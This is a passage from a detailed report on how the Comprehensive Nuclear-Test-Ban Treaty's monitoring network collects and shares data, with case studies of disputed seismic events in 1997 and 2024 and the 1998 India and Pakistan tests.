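| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations also gases such as xenon |

During the negotiations, diplomats compared possible designs by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion. The seismic stations turned out to detect even smaller explosions. Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays.

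Eleven hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans because a layer of water about 750 metres down carries sound for thousands of kilometres with little loss. Six of the stations have hydrophones (underwater microphones) moored in that layer. The other five use seismometers on steep island coasts to record the seismic waves that the sound produces when it strikes land. The seismometer stations cost much less but are worse at detecting explosions.

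The network is unfinished. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified the last American station, an infrasound array at Palmer Station in Antarctica. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the whole system is about 90 percent complete. The hydroacoustic part reached full coverage for the first time in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, after engineers fixed a cable at Diego Garcia that had been out of use for years. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations. Some of the gaps are political, because the plan includes stations in India and Pakistan, which have not signed the treaty.

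### From a recording to a bulletin

A primary station has to get its data to Vienna within five minutes. It signs the data with a secret key kept in tamper-resistant hardware, and anyone who receives them can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered them. The station also reports whether the door of its instrument vault is open. These precautions matter because each station stands on the territory of a state that might one day be suspected of a nuclear test.

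The International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's processing office, then looks for signals at each station and works out which ones came from the same event. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the timetable:

| Time after the event | What member states receive |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | First automatic list, from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| 4 hours | Second automatic list, adding infrasound and the auxiliary recordings that the IDC has requested |
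| 6 hours | Third automatic list, adding data that arrived late |
| Within 2 days | Reviewed Event Bulletin, corrected by analysts |

Coyne and colleagues describe how the IDC weights measurements to decide which events to list. The arrival time of a P wave at a primary station counts for 1.0. At an array, the wave's direction and its apparent speed across the sensors add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.8. An event needs 3.55 to get onto an automatic list, so two arrays are enough, with 3.6. The Reviewed Event Bulletin requires 4.6, which in practice takes a third primary station. Auxiliary stations add nothing to the total, but they improve the estimate of the event's location.

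So a small explosion could show up clearly at one primary array and a nearby auxiliary station and still not appear in any of the lists. If an event is missing from the bulletin, too few primary stations recorded it. In a dispute over a very small test, the lack of a bulletin entry therefore doesn't prove that there was no explosion.

In 2025 the member states' experts agreed that analysts should switch to using the output of NET-VISA as the starting point for building events. NET-VISA is a machine-learning program that applies Bayesian statistics to signals from the whole network. Analysts will still review the results.

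Radioactive debris takes much longer to detect because it may drift for days or weeks before reaching a station. An expert-reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects the sample. Because the sample does not show where the debris came from, analysts run weather models backwards to trace the air to possible sources, then check whether any of them matches an event in the seismic bulletin.

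### Who decides that a test took place

The member states, not the IDC, judge whether an event was a test. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the official text, assigns the handling of accusations to an Executive Council of 51 states, which the technical staff would only assist. The council would consult the states involved. It could then notify all member states, refer the case to a conference of the whole membership, or ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline.

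The council will not exist until the treaty enters into force. For now, a government that suspects a test can take its case to other governments or to the press, but no treaty body can rule on it or order an inspection.

The CTBTO does sometimes comment in public. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that after the United States alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the CTBTO's head stated that its sensors had found no sign of one. Governments could compare that statement with the underlying recordings, but most scientists could not.

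### What the confidentiality rule covers

Article II, paragraph 7 of the treaty requires each state to "treat as confidential and afford special handling to" data that it receives in confidence from the organization. Paragraph 6 requires the organization to protect what it learns about civil and military activities.

Paragraph 7 restricts only the states that receive data. It does not stop a host state from publishing what its own station records, and it does not list which data count as confidential. Because the treaty is not yet in force, the current restrictions come from policies that the member states have adopted through the Preparatory Commission. They could relax those policies without amending the treaty.

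Each signatory has a right to all the data and bulletins, which it gets through a secure account. Many states run a national data centre, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency. They can also name staff at other institutes as authorized users. A seismologist at one of these institutes may see everything within minutes, but only with the government's permission and under its confidentiality rules.

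States have equal rights to the monitoring data, but some have been unable to use it. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to help these states, and 17 of them have set up or revived a national data centre. A country without one depends on other governments to interpret the evidence.

The CTBTO passes the Reviewed Event Bulletin to the International Seismological Centre, which includes it in a free public catalogue. Anyone can look up the time, place and magnitude of an event there, but not the waveforms, which are needed to measure a P/S ratio or search for events the analysts missed.

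### The research contract

Scientists without government authorization can apply to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, or vDEC. Access is free, but as a rule only organizations can apply. According to CTBTO's *vDec*, the applicant describes a scientific project and the data it needs, and the CTBTO decides whether the project is viable and fits its policy. Everyone taking part then signs a confidentiality contract, along with someone who can legally bind the organization. At most three people may request data, and they must give their nationality. They receive data only for the stations and dates the study requires. They may publish their findings but may not publish or share the raw data.

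The CTBTO's policy, *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, requires researchers to send the organization any paper or talk in advance. If the CTBTO doesn't object within five working days, they may publish or present it. Staff check that the text covers "scientific achievements only." At the end of 2025 there were 28 active contracts, covering 60 users in 13 countries.

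A scientist almost certainly could not use this route to check a live allegation. The data come from the archive, so nobody can use them to follow an event as it unfolds, and the application takes time. The policy also states that "IDC products for specific verification cases are not involved," and it withholds any bulletin to which the IDC has applied its rules for screening out natural events.

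An old allegation is a harder case, because the delay no longer matters and the wording about verification cases covers the IDC's products but does not mention raw waveforms. A university could propose a study of detection methods for small explosions in western China and ask for recordings from June 2020. But the CTBTO would have to approve the project, and the members it answers to include both the accuser and the accused. It would also see the paper before publication, and could object that a conclusion about a particular country's conduct is more than a scientific achievement.

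Even if the paper were published, its readers could not download the same recordings and repeat the analysis without a contract of their own. The contract also makes open-ended searching difficult, because a researcher who finds something odd and wants data from another station has to request an amendment. vDEC has supported good research, including a study of an undersea volcano in the Pacific, and is a reasonable way to develop methods. But these restrictions make it a poor way to settle an argument.

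### Recordings that are open anyway

By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements that supply IMS data to their tsunami warning centres. The centres use the recordings to characterize an earthquake and judge whether it will cause a tsunami (Seismological Society of America, *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*, 2025). This exception shows that the member states will share data quickly for a purpose they all support, but it does not add data to the public archive.

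Host states own the data their stations record, so they can publish it themselves. Since 2014 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have published the data from all the hydroacoustic stations on their territory, which are four of the six hydrophone stations and one of the five coastal ones. The recordings are in the open archive that EarthScope now runs. In *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022), the seismologist Steven Gibbons explains how to use them and how to find substitutes for the stations that remain closed, working only with public data and free software.

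To show what the open stations can do, Gibbons used a 13-line program to request ten minutes of recordings from Wake Island in the Pacific, starting at the time of North Korea's test of 3 September 2017. The P wave took 7 minutes and 25 seconds to travel the roughly 4,300 km from the test site. It was clear on the island's seismometer and on all six hydrophones, since a wave in the rock below makes a pressure wave in the water.

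The hydrophones are in two groups of three, each a triangle with sides of about 2 km. Free software used the differences in arrival time to calculate that the wave came from about 300 degrees, which points towards North Korea. The wave crossed the sensors at roughly 15 km a second. Sound in water would have crossed at about 1.5 km a second, so the signal had travelled through the Earth.

For the closed stations, Gibbons looked for the nearest open seismometer:

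| Closed stations | Open substitute |
|---|---|
| Two hydrophone stations (HA03 and HA04) | Seismometers on nearby islands, which record the sound only after it reaches land |
| Two coastal stations (HA02 and HA05) | Seismometers almost at the same spots, whose records should be nearly identical |
| Two coastal stations (HA06 in Mexico and HA07 in Portugal) | None that Gibbons could find |

How well an open station can substitute for a closed one depends on the type of station. Two seismometers side by side record the same ground motion, so an outsider loses almost nothing when one of them is closed. An island seismometer is a weaker replacement for hydrophones, because some energy is lost when the sound hits the land and a single seismometer cannot measure direction as a triangle of hydrophones can. A clear signal on the island seismometer is mainly useful as a sign that the closed hydrophone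 recording might be worth applying for.

The same approach works for seismic stations on land, and sometimes no substitute is necessary because some stations belong to both the IMS and the Global Seismographic Network. Their recordings are public regardless of the CTBTO's rules. If such a station is an auxiliary one, the open archive may hold more of its data than the IDC does. Under the treaty's design, auxiliary stations send only the segments that the IDC requests, while Global Seismographic Network stations stream continuously to the archive.

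Radionuclide data are much harder to replace than seismic data. Many independent seismometers record the same earthquake, but a passing cloud of xenon may cross only one suitable sampling station. Without radionuclide data, an outsider can at best show the location and size of an explosion, but not that it was nuclear.

Openness of this kind depends on the host. As Gibbons points out, any of the three governments could stop publishing whenever it liked.

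### When a state stops sending data

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. American analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The explosion was not a nuclear test, but it could have released radioactive material, and Russia had seven IMS radionuclide stations.

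Two days later, the two stations closest to the site went offline. According to a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, this was just before any particles were likely to reach them (The Moscow Times, 2019). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven stations were still transmitting by 13 August. Two more were back by 20 August, and Zerbo announced that they were also sending the data from the days they had missed.

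Russian officials first blamed communication and network problems. They then argued that they had no duty to share the data, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called transmission "strictly voluntary" and said the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for the outages. If each station were down 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least five of the seven down at once would be about 1 in 5,700. A fault in a shared network, which was roughly Russia's first explanation, could disable several together, but it would also have to occur within two days of the accident and affect the two stations nearest to it. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the James Martin Center in California, thought Russia wanted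 to keep others from learning about the release, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*. Nobody outside Russia has proved this, but it is the more likely explanation, especially since officials first gave a technical excuse and then claimed Russia was within its rights.

Ryabkov did have a legal point. CTBTO (2025) says that states will receive data for checking compliance after the treaty enters into force, and until then the system runs provisionally. A state that switches off its stations before then damages trust in the system but does not break a treaty in force.

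The complaint about China is weaker. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reports that in 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations," which China denied. In Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*, a CTBTO spokeswoman said that five Chinese stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after their testing and certification, because the two sides had not yet agreed on contracts for operating them. They concluded the contracts in August 2019 and the data resumed, with almost no interruption from September.

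Both descriptions could fit the same gap, since a government can delay signing a contract on purpose. But the organization waiting for the data did not accuse China of blocking them, and a later American report left out the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. If the CTBTO's account is right, the certified stations were transmitting again nine months before the alleged test of June 2020, so the earlier gap can't have hidden it.

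Most gaps have ordinary causes, as they do in the open network. The CTBTO's list of causes includes rodents that chew through cables. Host states must also pay to run their own auxiliary stations, and some poorer countries struggle to do so. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation as part of a repair effort that relies on money from the European Union and other donors. A gap is therefore suspicious only when its timing is, as it was after Nyonoksa.

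### Should the data be public?

Defenders of confidentiality point out that governments agreed to host these stations and share their data solely to check for nuclear explosions. The treaty commits the organization to doing this in the least intrusive way possible. A state whose data is used to study a missile accident can fairly say that it never agreed to that. In 2019, Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling because the organization had shared information with the public. If membership required publication, some governments might transmit less data or refuse to host stations. Everyone would then know less, including the states that rely on the network because they have no satellites or spies.

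They also have a point about sovereignty. An accusation of nuclear testing can have serious consequences, and under the treaty states are responsible for making one and answering for it, not staff in Vienna or individual professors.

The data could also be misread. Xenon levels in the atmosphere vary widely for reasons unconnected with nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO has been running a project since 2008 to understand this background. A newspaper that found a spike in the raw numbers could easily report a test that never happened. The IDC's screened bulletins could be misread in the same way, because someone who doesn't know the method may assume that an event the screening fails to set aside as natural is a suspected test.

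One argument for releasing the data is that open seismic networks have led to discoveries nobody had in mind when they began. Woodward and Hafner (2021), in *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks*, list examples concerning landslides, glaciers, wildfires and climate. They credit these discoveries to data that are completely unrestricted and well documented, and note that the IMS covers some regions where no other data exist. Both worked for IRIS, whose purpose was to distribute open data, so they were not neutral, but the discoveries are real. Gibbons adds that the more people use the network, the more support it will have when its budget is decided.

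For disputes about tests, the strongest reason to make the waveforms public is that a state with good recordings may keep quiet to protect an ally or overstate its case against a rival. Other specialists could use them to catch mistakes or exaggerations. The technical obstacles are small. The CTBTO's links carry about 36 gigabytes a day, and a registered user may download more than 25 times that much from EarthScope's open archive.

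These arguments are weaker for seismic data than for radionuclide data. Seismic waveforms reveal little that a state could keep private anyway, because stations in neighbouring countries record the same waves. Russian and Pakistani state bodies already host open stations, and it is hard to see what either country would lose if more seismic recordings became public. The risk of misreading the data is also smaller when hundreds of seismologists can correct an error within days. Radionuclide data can expose an accident at a reactor or a weapons site, and in this case some evidence supports the fear that states would switch off their stations. But people living downwind of such an accident would have the best reason to want the data published.

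## Two earthquakes suspected of being tests: the Kara Sea in 1997 and Iran in 2024

Seismologists have used open recordings to rebut at least two prominent claims that an earthquake was a nuclear test. In 1997, US officials suspected Russia of testing after a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, in the Arctic, and American seismologists corrected them. In 2024, many social media users decided that an earthquake in Iran was that country's first nuclear test.

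### A garbled alert in August 1997

Early on 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty eleven months earlier. The Pentagon was running a prototype of the treaty's data centre in Arlington, Virginia. About an hour after the event, the centre's computers calculated a location at sea that excluded the test site.

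Two days later the CIA nevertheless told senior policymakers that Russia had probably conducted a test. Smith (1997) reconstructed how this happened in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a front-page investigation for the Washington Post. Satellite photographs had shown test equipment going into the ground at Novaya Zemlya, with cables running to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. Russia later told Washington that it had been doing weapons experiments without nuclear fission, which the treaty allows and which the United States was also doing in Nevada.

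A committee chaired by the CIA then looked at the seismic data. It discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because it considered those sensors poorly calibrated. It concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The Russian station, at Norilsk, was the only one of the five in use that lay east of the event, so discarding it left none on that side. *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a newspaper article by the Yale geophysicist Park, explains that with very few stations the area of possible locations covered much of Novaya Zemlya, and that adding more stations shrank it to a patch of sea.

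The alert was worse than the analysis because it placed the event at the test site without qualification and gave the coordinates of an old Russian test. Intelligence officials could not explain to Smith why it used those coordinates. Based on the alert, the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

The story became public ten days after the alert. The timeline below draws on Smith; a news report by Cerniello, *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*; and a long account by the Columbia University seismologist Sykes (1997), *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*.

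| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 August | NORSAR, Norway's seismological centre, faxes the Pentagon that the event was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site |
| 28 August | The Washington Times reports a suspected test. A Pentagon spokesman confirms an event "with explosive characteristics" but says officials have reached no conclusion |
| 29 August | Russia's atomic energy minister calls it "an ordinary earthquake". Senator Jon Kyl asks when the administration will "get serious about Russian violations" |
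| 4 September | A classified Air Force study puts the event offshore, 130 km from the test site, and calls it probably an earthquake. The press reports this in mid-September |
| 11 September | British government scientists tell the Pentagon that it resembles a 1986 earthquake in the Kara Sea |
| 17 October | Robert Bell of the National Security Council says it was "more likely than not explosive in nature" |
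| 4 November | The CIA says the event was not nuclear, but not whether it was an earthquake |

The US government therefore had the right location from the first hour. The Pentagon official whom the Washington Times quoted by name had received the Norwegian fax a week before the article appeared. Sykes believed that the leaks were meant to discredit the treaty, which President Clinton was about to send to the Senate. This was an inference, and Sykes supported the treaty. The garbled alert explains the original mistake without any such motive, but it does not explain why officials kept giving out the old account after the correction arrived.

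The Pentagon also kept the prototype centre's analysis from other scientists. The centre's director, Robert North, was due to present the data at a research conference on 25 September and to say that the event was most likely an earthquake. Defense Department officials objected, and the talk was cancelled. The official who withdrew it told Smith that the paper had not been vetted and that this was a matter of timing. Others privately called the cancellation censorship.

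### The recording at Kevo

Anyone could look up the event's location, because the prototype centre then put its reviewed bulletin on the web. Waveforms were harder to get. The Air Force, which ran the American national data centre, released them for only three US stations, and Sykes reports that many American seismologists could not obtain the treaty system's recordings through the centre. The treaty system's best instrument for the area, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, was also under repair after a power surge.

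Kevo, a station in northern Finland close to ARCESS, filled the gap. It belonged to the Global Seismographic Network, so its recordings, including those of past Soviet tests, were in the open archive. Park described such data as "available to anyone with a modem". University seismologists were soon faxing one another seismograms of the new event beside those of old explosions and earthquakes.

*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997), a commentary in Nature by two Columbia seismologists, compared Kevo's recordings of the event and of the Soviet test of 24 October 1990. The gap between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 event. Richards and Kim calculated that the event was 1,127 km from Kevo and the explosion 1,048 km, a difference of 79 km. The 0.11 seconds per kilometre used earlier for the crust gives a little over 70 km, because waves on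 such long paths travel mostly through deeper, faster rock, where each second of the gap corresponds to slightly more distance. The two sets of waves crossed nearly the same rock, so errors in the assumed wave speeds largely cancel, and this comparison alone rules out the test site.

However, it gives only a distance from Kevo. A Los Alamos report, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), added the same measurement from KBS, a station on Spitsbergen. Measurements from the two open stations, each compared with an old explosion, put the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site, and were enough to refute the CIA's coordinates.

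Richards and Kim also found that the event had a much lower P/S ratio than the explosions, as expected for an earthquake. The Los Alamos team got the same result above 4 hertz, where the event fell among the region's earthquakes and well apart from nuclear explosions.

NORSAR's analysts searched the Spitsbergen array's recordings by eye and found a magnitude 2.6 aftershock from the same spot, a little over four hours after the first event. The bulletin did not list it because it was too small to meet the data centre's criteria for an event (Ringdal et al., 1997, *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*). The aftershock suggested an earthquake, since aftershocks are common after earthquakes and Richards and Kim argued that those of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. However, NORSAR would have preferred to find several aftershocks, and it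 found only one in two weeks of recordings.

The event's size had also been overstated. The data centre's magnitude of 3.9 was an average from two stations, with no correction for the unusually strong signals that Scandinavian stations record from this direction. Small events tend to register only at such sensitive stations, so the average is too high. Sykes compared the event's amplitudes at three stations with those of the 1986 earthquake at the same stations and got 3.25. Richards and Kim used 3.5, as did NORSAR. The Washington Times had reported a test of 100 to 1,000 tons. If the event had been a normal underground explosion, Sykes's magnitude would have meant about 50 tons.

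Two other claims in that newspaper report were bad seismology. A Pentagon official had said that the waves began too sharply for an earthquake, but some earthquake waves also begin sharply, depending on the direction in which they leave the fault. The newspaper also reported that instruments had put the depth at zero, which would not fit an earthquake. In fact, analysts had set the depth to zero, as they commonly do for small events, because the nearest stations were too far away to determine it.

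### What the experts still disputed

Richards and Kim called the event an earthquake largely because of its location. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test would have either required a large drilling operation or produced underwater sound or radioactive debris. The CIA searched for such evidence for two months and found none. This argument is very strong against a nuclear test but weaker against an ordinary explosion in the water. Some officials also wondered whether the hull of a submarine that Russia had dumped in the Kara Sea had collapsed.

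The P/S ratio was supposed to settle that, but Ringdal (1997), in *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya*, raised a serious objection. He agreed that the ratio at Kevo was much lower for the 1997 event than for the 1990 explosion. But the 1990 explosion was close to 50 kilotons and about two magnitude units larger. NORSAR's array in Norway had recorded Soviet tests from magnitude 3.8 to 6.0, and their P/S ratios rose steadily with size. A small explosion might therefore have a low ratio because it was small. Kevo had no recording of a small nuclear explosion to check this against, so Ringdal called the evidence inconclusive.

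In *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions*, Kim, Fisk and Bottone measured the effect at each frequency in the same Norwegian recordings. At 2 hertz the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.37 per magnitude unit, so an explosion two units smaller would have a ratio about 5.5 times lower, which would be enough to mislead an analyst. At 4 hertz the slope was only 0.04, which changes the ratio by a factor of 1.2 over the same range. They also examined Chinese tests recorded in Kazakhstan and found a very weak trend at one station and none at the other.

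This answers most of Ringdal's objection, because the Kevo comparison used frequencies of 3 to 8 hertz. Some doubt remains at the lower end, since the slope at 3 hertz was still 0.23. The trend also depends heavily on two small tests. Each was a single explosion, whereas the larger tests consisted of several explosions in separate tunnels, so nobody can tell from these recordings whether size or firing pattern caused the difference.

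Before the CIA reached its final position, its director, George Tenet, convened a panel of four outside experts. The agency's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported their view that the event "was not nuclear" but that experts could not say for certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the four, the physicist Eugene Herrin, had told the Washington Post two weeks earlier that it was an earthquake and "not an ambiguous event". An intelligence official told Smith that the agency wanted positive evidence and had few recordings of past earthquakes in the area.

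Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, provided positive evidence by rereading every available record of the event, from 23 stations, and allowing for different wave speeds along different paths. They concluded that it was deeper than 10 km and probably at about 20 km or more, which is too deep for anyone to set off a bomb. The recordings also lacked the repeated pulses that an underwater explosion makes as its gas bubble expands and collapses. The published version, *Comparison of Location Procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2007), gives a depth range of 10 to 30 km and concludes that the event was most likely an earthquake.

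The depth estimate worked only with both the P and the S wave from Amderma, the nearest station. Amderma was not a treaty station, and the Norwegians had received its recordings through a Russian seismological centre weeks after the event. So the open stations were enough to refute the accusation against Russia, but resolving the last technical doubt took five years and the cooperation of Russian scientists.

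### Semnan, October 2024

A magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck Semnan province in northern Iran at 19:15 universal time on 5 October 2024. People were expecting an Israeli strike on Iran that week. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) analyses both the earthquake and the rumour that it was a nuclear test.

For the earthquake, they used surface waves from 22 stations around the world to calculate a moment tensor, a set of six numbers describing how the rock at the source deformed. The largest number describes rock sliding past rock, as in an earthquake, and the whole set fits a reverse fault, where compression pushes one block up over the other. The Arabian and Eurasian plates are squeezing Iran's interior between them, so this is the usual kind of earthquake there. A magnitude 4.6 earthquake in August 2015 had almost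 the same location and mechanism.

The rest of the seismic evidence was less clear. The open archive had no recordings from within about 550 km, and nearly all the regional stations were to the northeast. The median P/S ratio was 1.17, which is high for an earthquake, and an analyst who relied on a standard cutoff might have suspected a test. But three other events in the area also had high or very variable ratios, so Fernando and colleagues attribute the figure to the region. S waves fade rapidly in parts of the Middle East, which would raise the ratio.

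They could not measure the depth either, so they fixed it at 12 km, the default for their method. The US Geological Survey (USGS) had listed it as 10 km, also a default. Because neither depth is a measurement, the evidence for an earthquake is the mechanism and the match with earlier earthquakes, which together are convincing.

The CTBTO reached the same conclusion from its own network. CTBTO (2024) gave the event a magnitude of 4.2, based on more than 25 stations, and described it as consistent with earthquakes in the area in 2015 and 2018. It also reported a magnitude 4.0 earthquake sixteen hours earlier and placed both in northern Semnan, although the coordinates it gave are some 500 km apart, an error that does not affect the conclusion.

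### How the rumour spread

The first post about the earthquake on Twitter/X, at 19:26, was accurate, and automated accounts copied it word for word. At 19:32, someone replied to one of the copies that the earthquake was an Israeli attack. At 19:38, 23 minutes after the earthquake, another reply called it a nuclear test.

A false automatic alert made things worse. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) watches for bursts of online searches and posts about earthquakes, which often reveal an earthquake before the instruments do. News from Iran apparently set off such a burst in Israel, and at 19:36 the centre announced a possible earthquake near Tel Aviv. Users took the event in Iran and the supposed one in Israel for an exchange of attacks. The centre withdrew the alert 15 minutes later, but the alert had more than 140,000 views and the withdrawal fewer than 20,000.

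Within a day, people were posting seismograms as proof of a nuclear test. Many showed a recording from Garni in Armenia, a station of the Global Seismographic Network, next to a diagram from a paper on the P/S ratios of nuclear tests. The recording was real, but it showed a small tremor near the station almost seven hours before the earthquake. Some posts added that the "lack of compressional wave" pointed to a bomb, but explosions produce strong compressional (P) waves. Others quoted unnamed Armenian scientists, whom Fernando and colleagues could not trace and suspect were invented.

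The default depth of 10 km caused confusion, as it had in 1997. Some users thought it was too shallow for an earthquake, and others took it as a sign of a very advanced weapons programme. One of the first people to post the Garni seismogram correctly explained that the figure was only a default, and argued that a test nearer the surface was therefore still possible. Users also cited the absence of an aftershock, but many earthquakes followed in the region, and nuclear tests can have aftershocks too.

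Fernando and colleagues are cautious about calling any of this deliberate, except in the case of accounts that imitated the BBC and other news organizations to announce an Iranian test. One of the most widely shared posts of the Garni recording came from an account that earlier reporting had linked to pro-Russian disinformation.

English-language news sites then picked up the story, especially in India, and nearly all of them treated a test as at least possible. Some reprinted the wrong seismogram. Persian-language outlets on different sides of Iranian politics did much better. They relied on the Iranian Seismological Center and interviewed local seismologists, and even those that discussed the nuclear theory concluded that the earthquake was natural.

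### Speed and reach

Corrections came much faster in 2024 than in 1997. The CTBTO's finding was public by 7 October 2024, when TASS's *Nuclear test ban organization says Iranian seismic event looks like earthquake* quoted a Russian diplomat who had posted it on Telegram. The rumour had been circulating for most of two days when the finding came out. The CTBTO published its own web statement on 9 October, the same day as Baruah's (2024) fact check, *Earthquake or nuclear test in Iran?*. In 1997, the first newspaper story appeared in the Washington Times twelve days after the event. Park's article followed four weeks after that story, and the commentary in Nature eight weeks after it.

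When Fernando and colleagues checked, the CTBTO's post on X about the earthquake had fewer than 5,000 views, while the most widespread false post had more than 30,000. View counts don't show what people believed, and some people will have read the correction elsewhere. Still, the counts and the false alert for Tel Aviv suggest that most people who saw the claim never saw the rebuttal. *The Propagation of Seismic Waves, Misinformation and Disinformation*, a conference abstract on the same research, notes that there were nevertheless no significant geopolitical consequences.

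In 1997 far fewer people had to change their minds than in 2024, and scientists knew who they were. Even so, two months after the event the National Security Council's specialist had apparently not heard that the CIA had no evidence of an explosion. The CIA marked its November statement "for use in response to query", meaning it was for people who asked. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that the CIA's refusal to call the event an earthquake was at odds with the views of many respected seismologists. Parts of the original story lasted for years. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*, explains that further analysis had dispelled the fears, but still describes the event as consistent with a blast of 100 to 1,000 tons.

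In 1997 the government already had the correct answer, and the open recording from Kevo let outsiders demonstrate it publicly while officials were calling the event unresolved. It also gave journalists better evidence than the anonymous sources on either side. In 2024 the official bodies were right from the start. Open recordings let university scientists confirm the CTBTO's verdict without access to its data, which is useful to anyone who distrusts the organization, but their paper appeared four months later. Meanwhile, the most persuasive image supporting the rumour had come from the same archive. Anyone could have requested the Garni recording for the correct 15 minutes and exposed the mistake, but few people know how, and those who do did not act quickly enough.

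The simplest fix Fernando and colleagues propose is to publish "Depth: unconstrained (fixed at 10 km)" instead of "Depth: 10 km (fixed)". This takes no extra work and would have removed one source of confusion in both cases. They also suggest calculating moment tensors quickly for smaller earthquakes. The USGS does this routinely only at magnitude 5.0 and above, although good regional stations can support it down to about 4.5. The extra calculations would take analysts' time, and a poorly constrained result could itself start a rumour.

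Their other idea is for seismologists to answer false claims on social media within hours. This would probably have helped most in the Iranian case, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Many academics have left X, and those who reply there risk harassment. If official bodies began commenting on every suspicious earthquake, people might also draw conclusions from the ones they didn't comment on.

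## Checking the announced tests of India and Pakistan in 1998

India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests in May 1998, so seismologists used open recordings to check the announced number and size of the explosions rather than whether tests had taken place. They found no signal from two of the five explosions India announced.

The largest device was India's thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a second stage powered by fusion. If its yield was much lower than announced, the second stage had probably failed. The claims in the table come from *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) and a NORSAR report, *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (Kvaerna, 1998). The estimates are by Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, as summarized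 in Frontline's *Yields called into question* (1998).

| Date | Government's claim | Magnitude (mb) | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May, India | Three devices: 43 kt (thermonuclear), 12 kt (fission) and 0.2 kt | 5.0 to 5.2 | 10–15 kt in total |
| 13 May, India | Two devices: 0.5 and 0.3 kt | No signal | At most 0.10–0.15 kt in total |
| 28 May, Pakistan | Five devices, 40–45 kt in total | 4.6 | 9–12 kt in total |
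| 30 May, Pakistan | One device, 15–18 kt | 4.3 | 4–6 kt |

### How large were the explosions?

Explosions set off close together at the same moment produce a single seismic signal, so recordings from distant stations can't show how many there were. India said it fired its three devices of 11 May simultaneously, with the two large ones in shafts about a kilometre apart. The recordings fit that account, but they would fit a single device just as well, since they give only a total yield.

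Wallace started from the US Geological Survey's magnitude of 5.2, which the Semipalatinsk formula converts to exactly 10 kilotons. Brian Barker and 18 colleagues, including Wallace, published the other main analysis in *Science* that September. *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998) reports that Barker's team used the prototype treaty data centre's magnitude of 5.0 and arrived at 9 to 16 kilotons.

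A magnitude of 5.0 gives only 5.4 kilotons with the same formula, so Barker's team must also have relied on something else, probably the spectrum of the P waves, or how their strength varies with frequency. Frontline's *Spectral defence* (2009) explains that they averaged the spectrum over 20 stations and found it very similar to those of Soviet tests at Shagan River, part of Semipalatinsk, and unlike those of Nevada tests. This similarity was also why they chose the Semipalatinsk constants.

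Nobody outside India had an explosion of known size at Pokhran, the Indian test site, against which to calibrate these estimates. Van der Vink and colleagues estimated the total at 12 kilotons, with a range of 5 to 25. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories had first estimated 15 to 25, as Physics Today (1998) reported. All of these estimates are less than half of the 55 kilotons India claimed.

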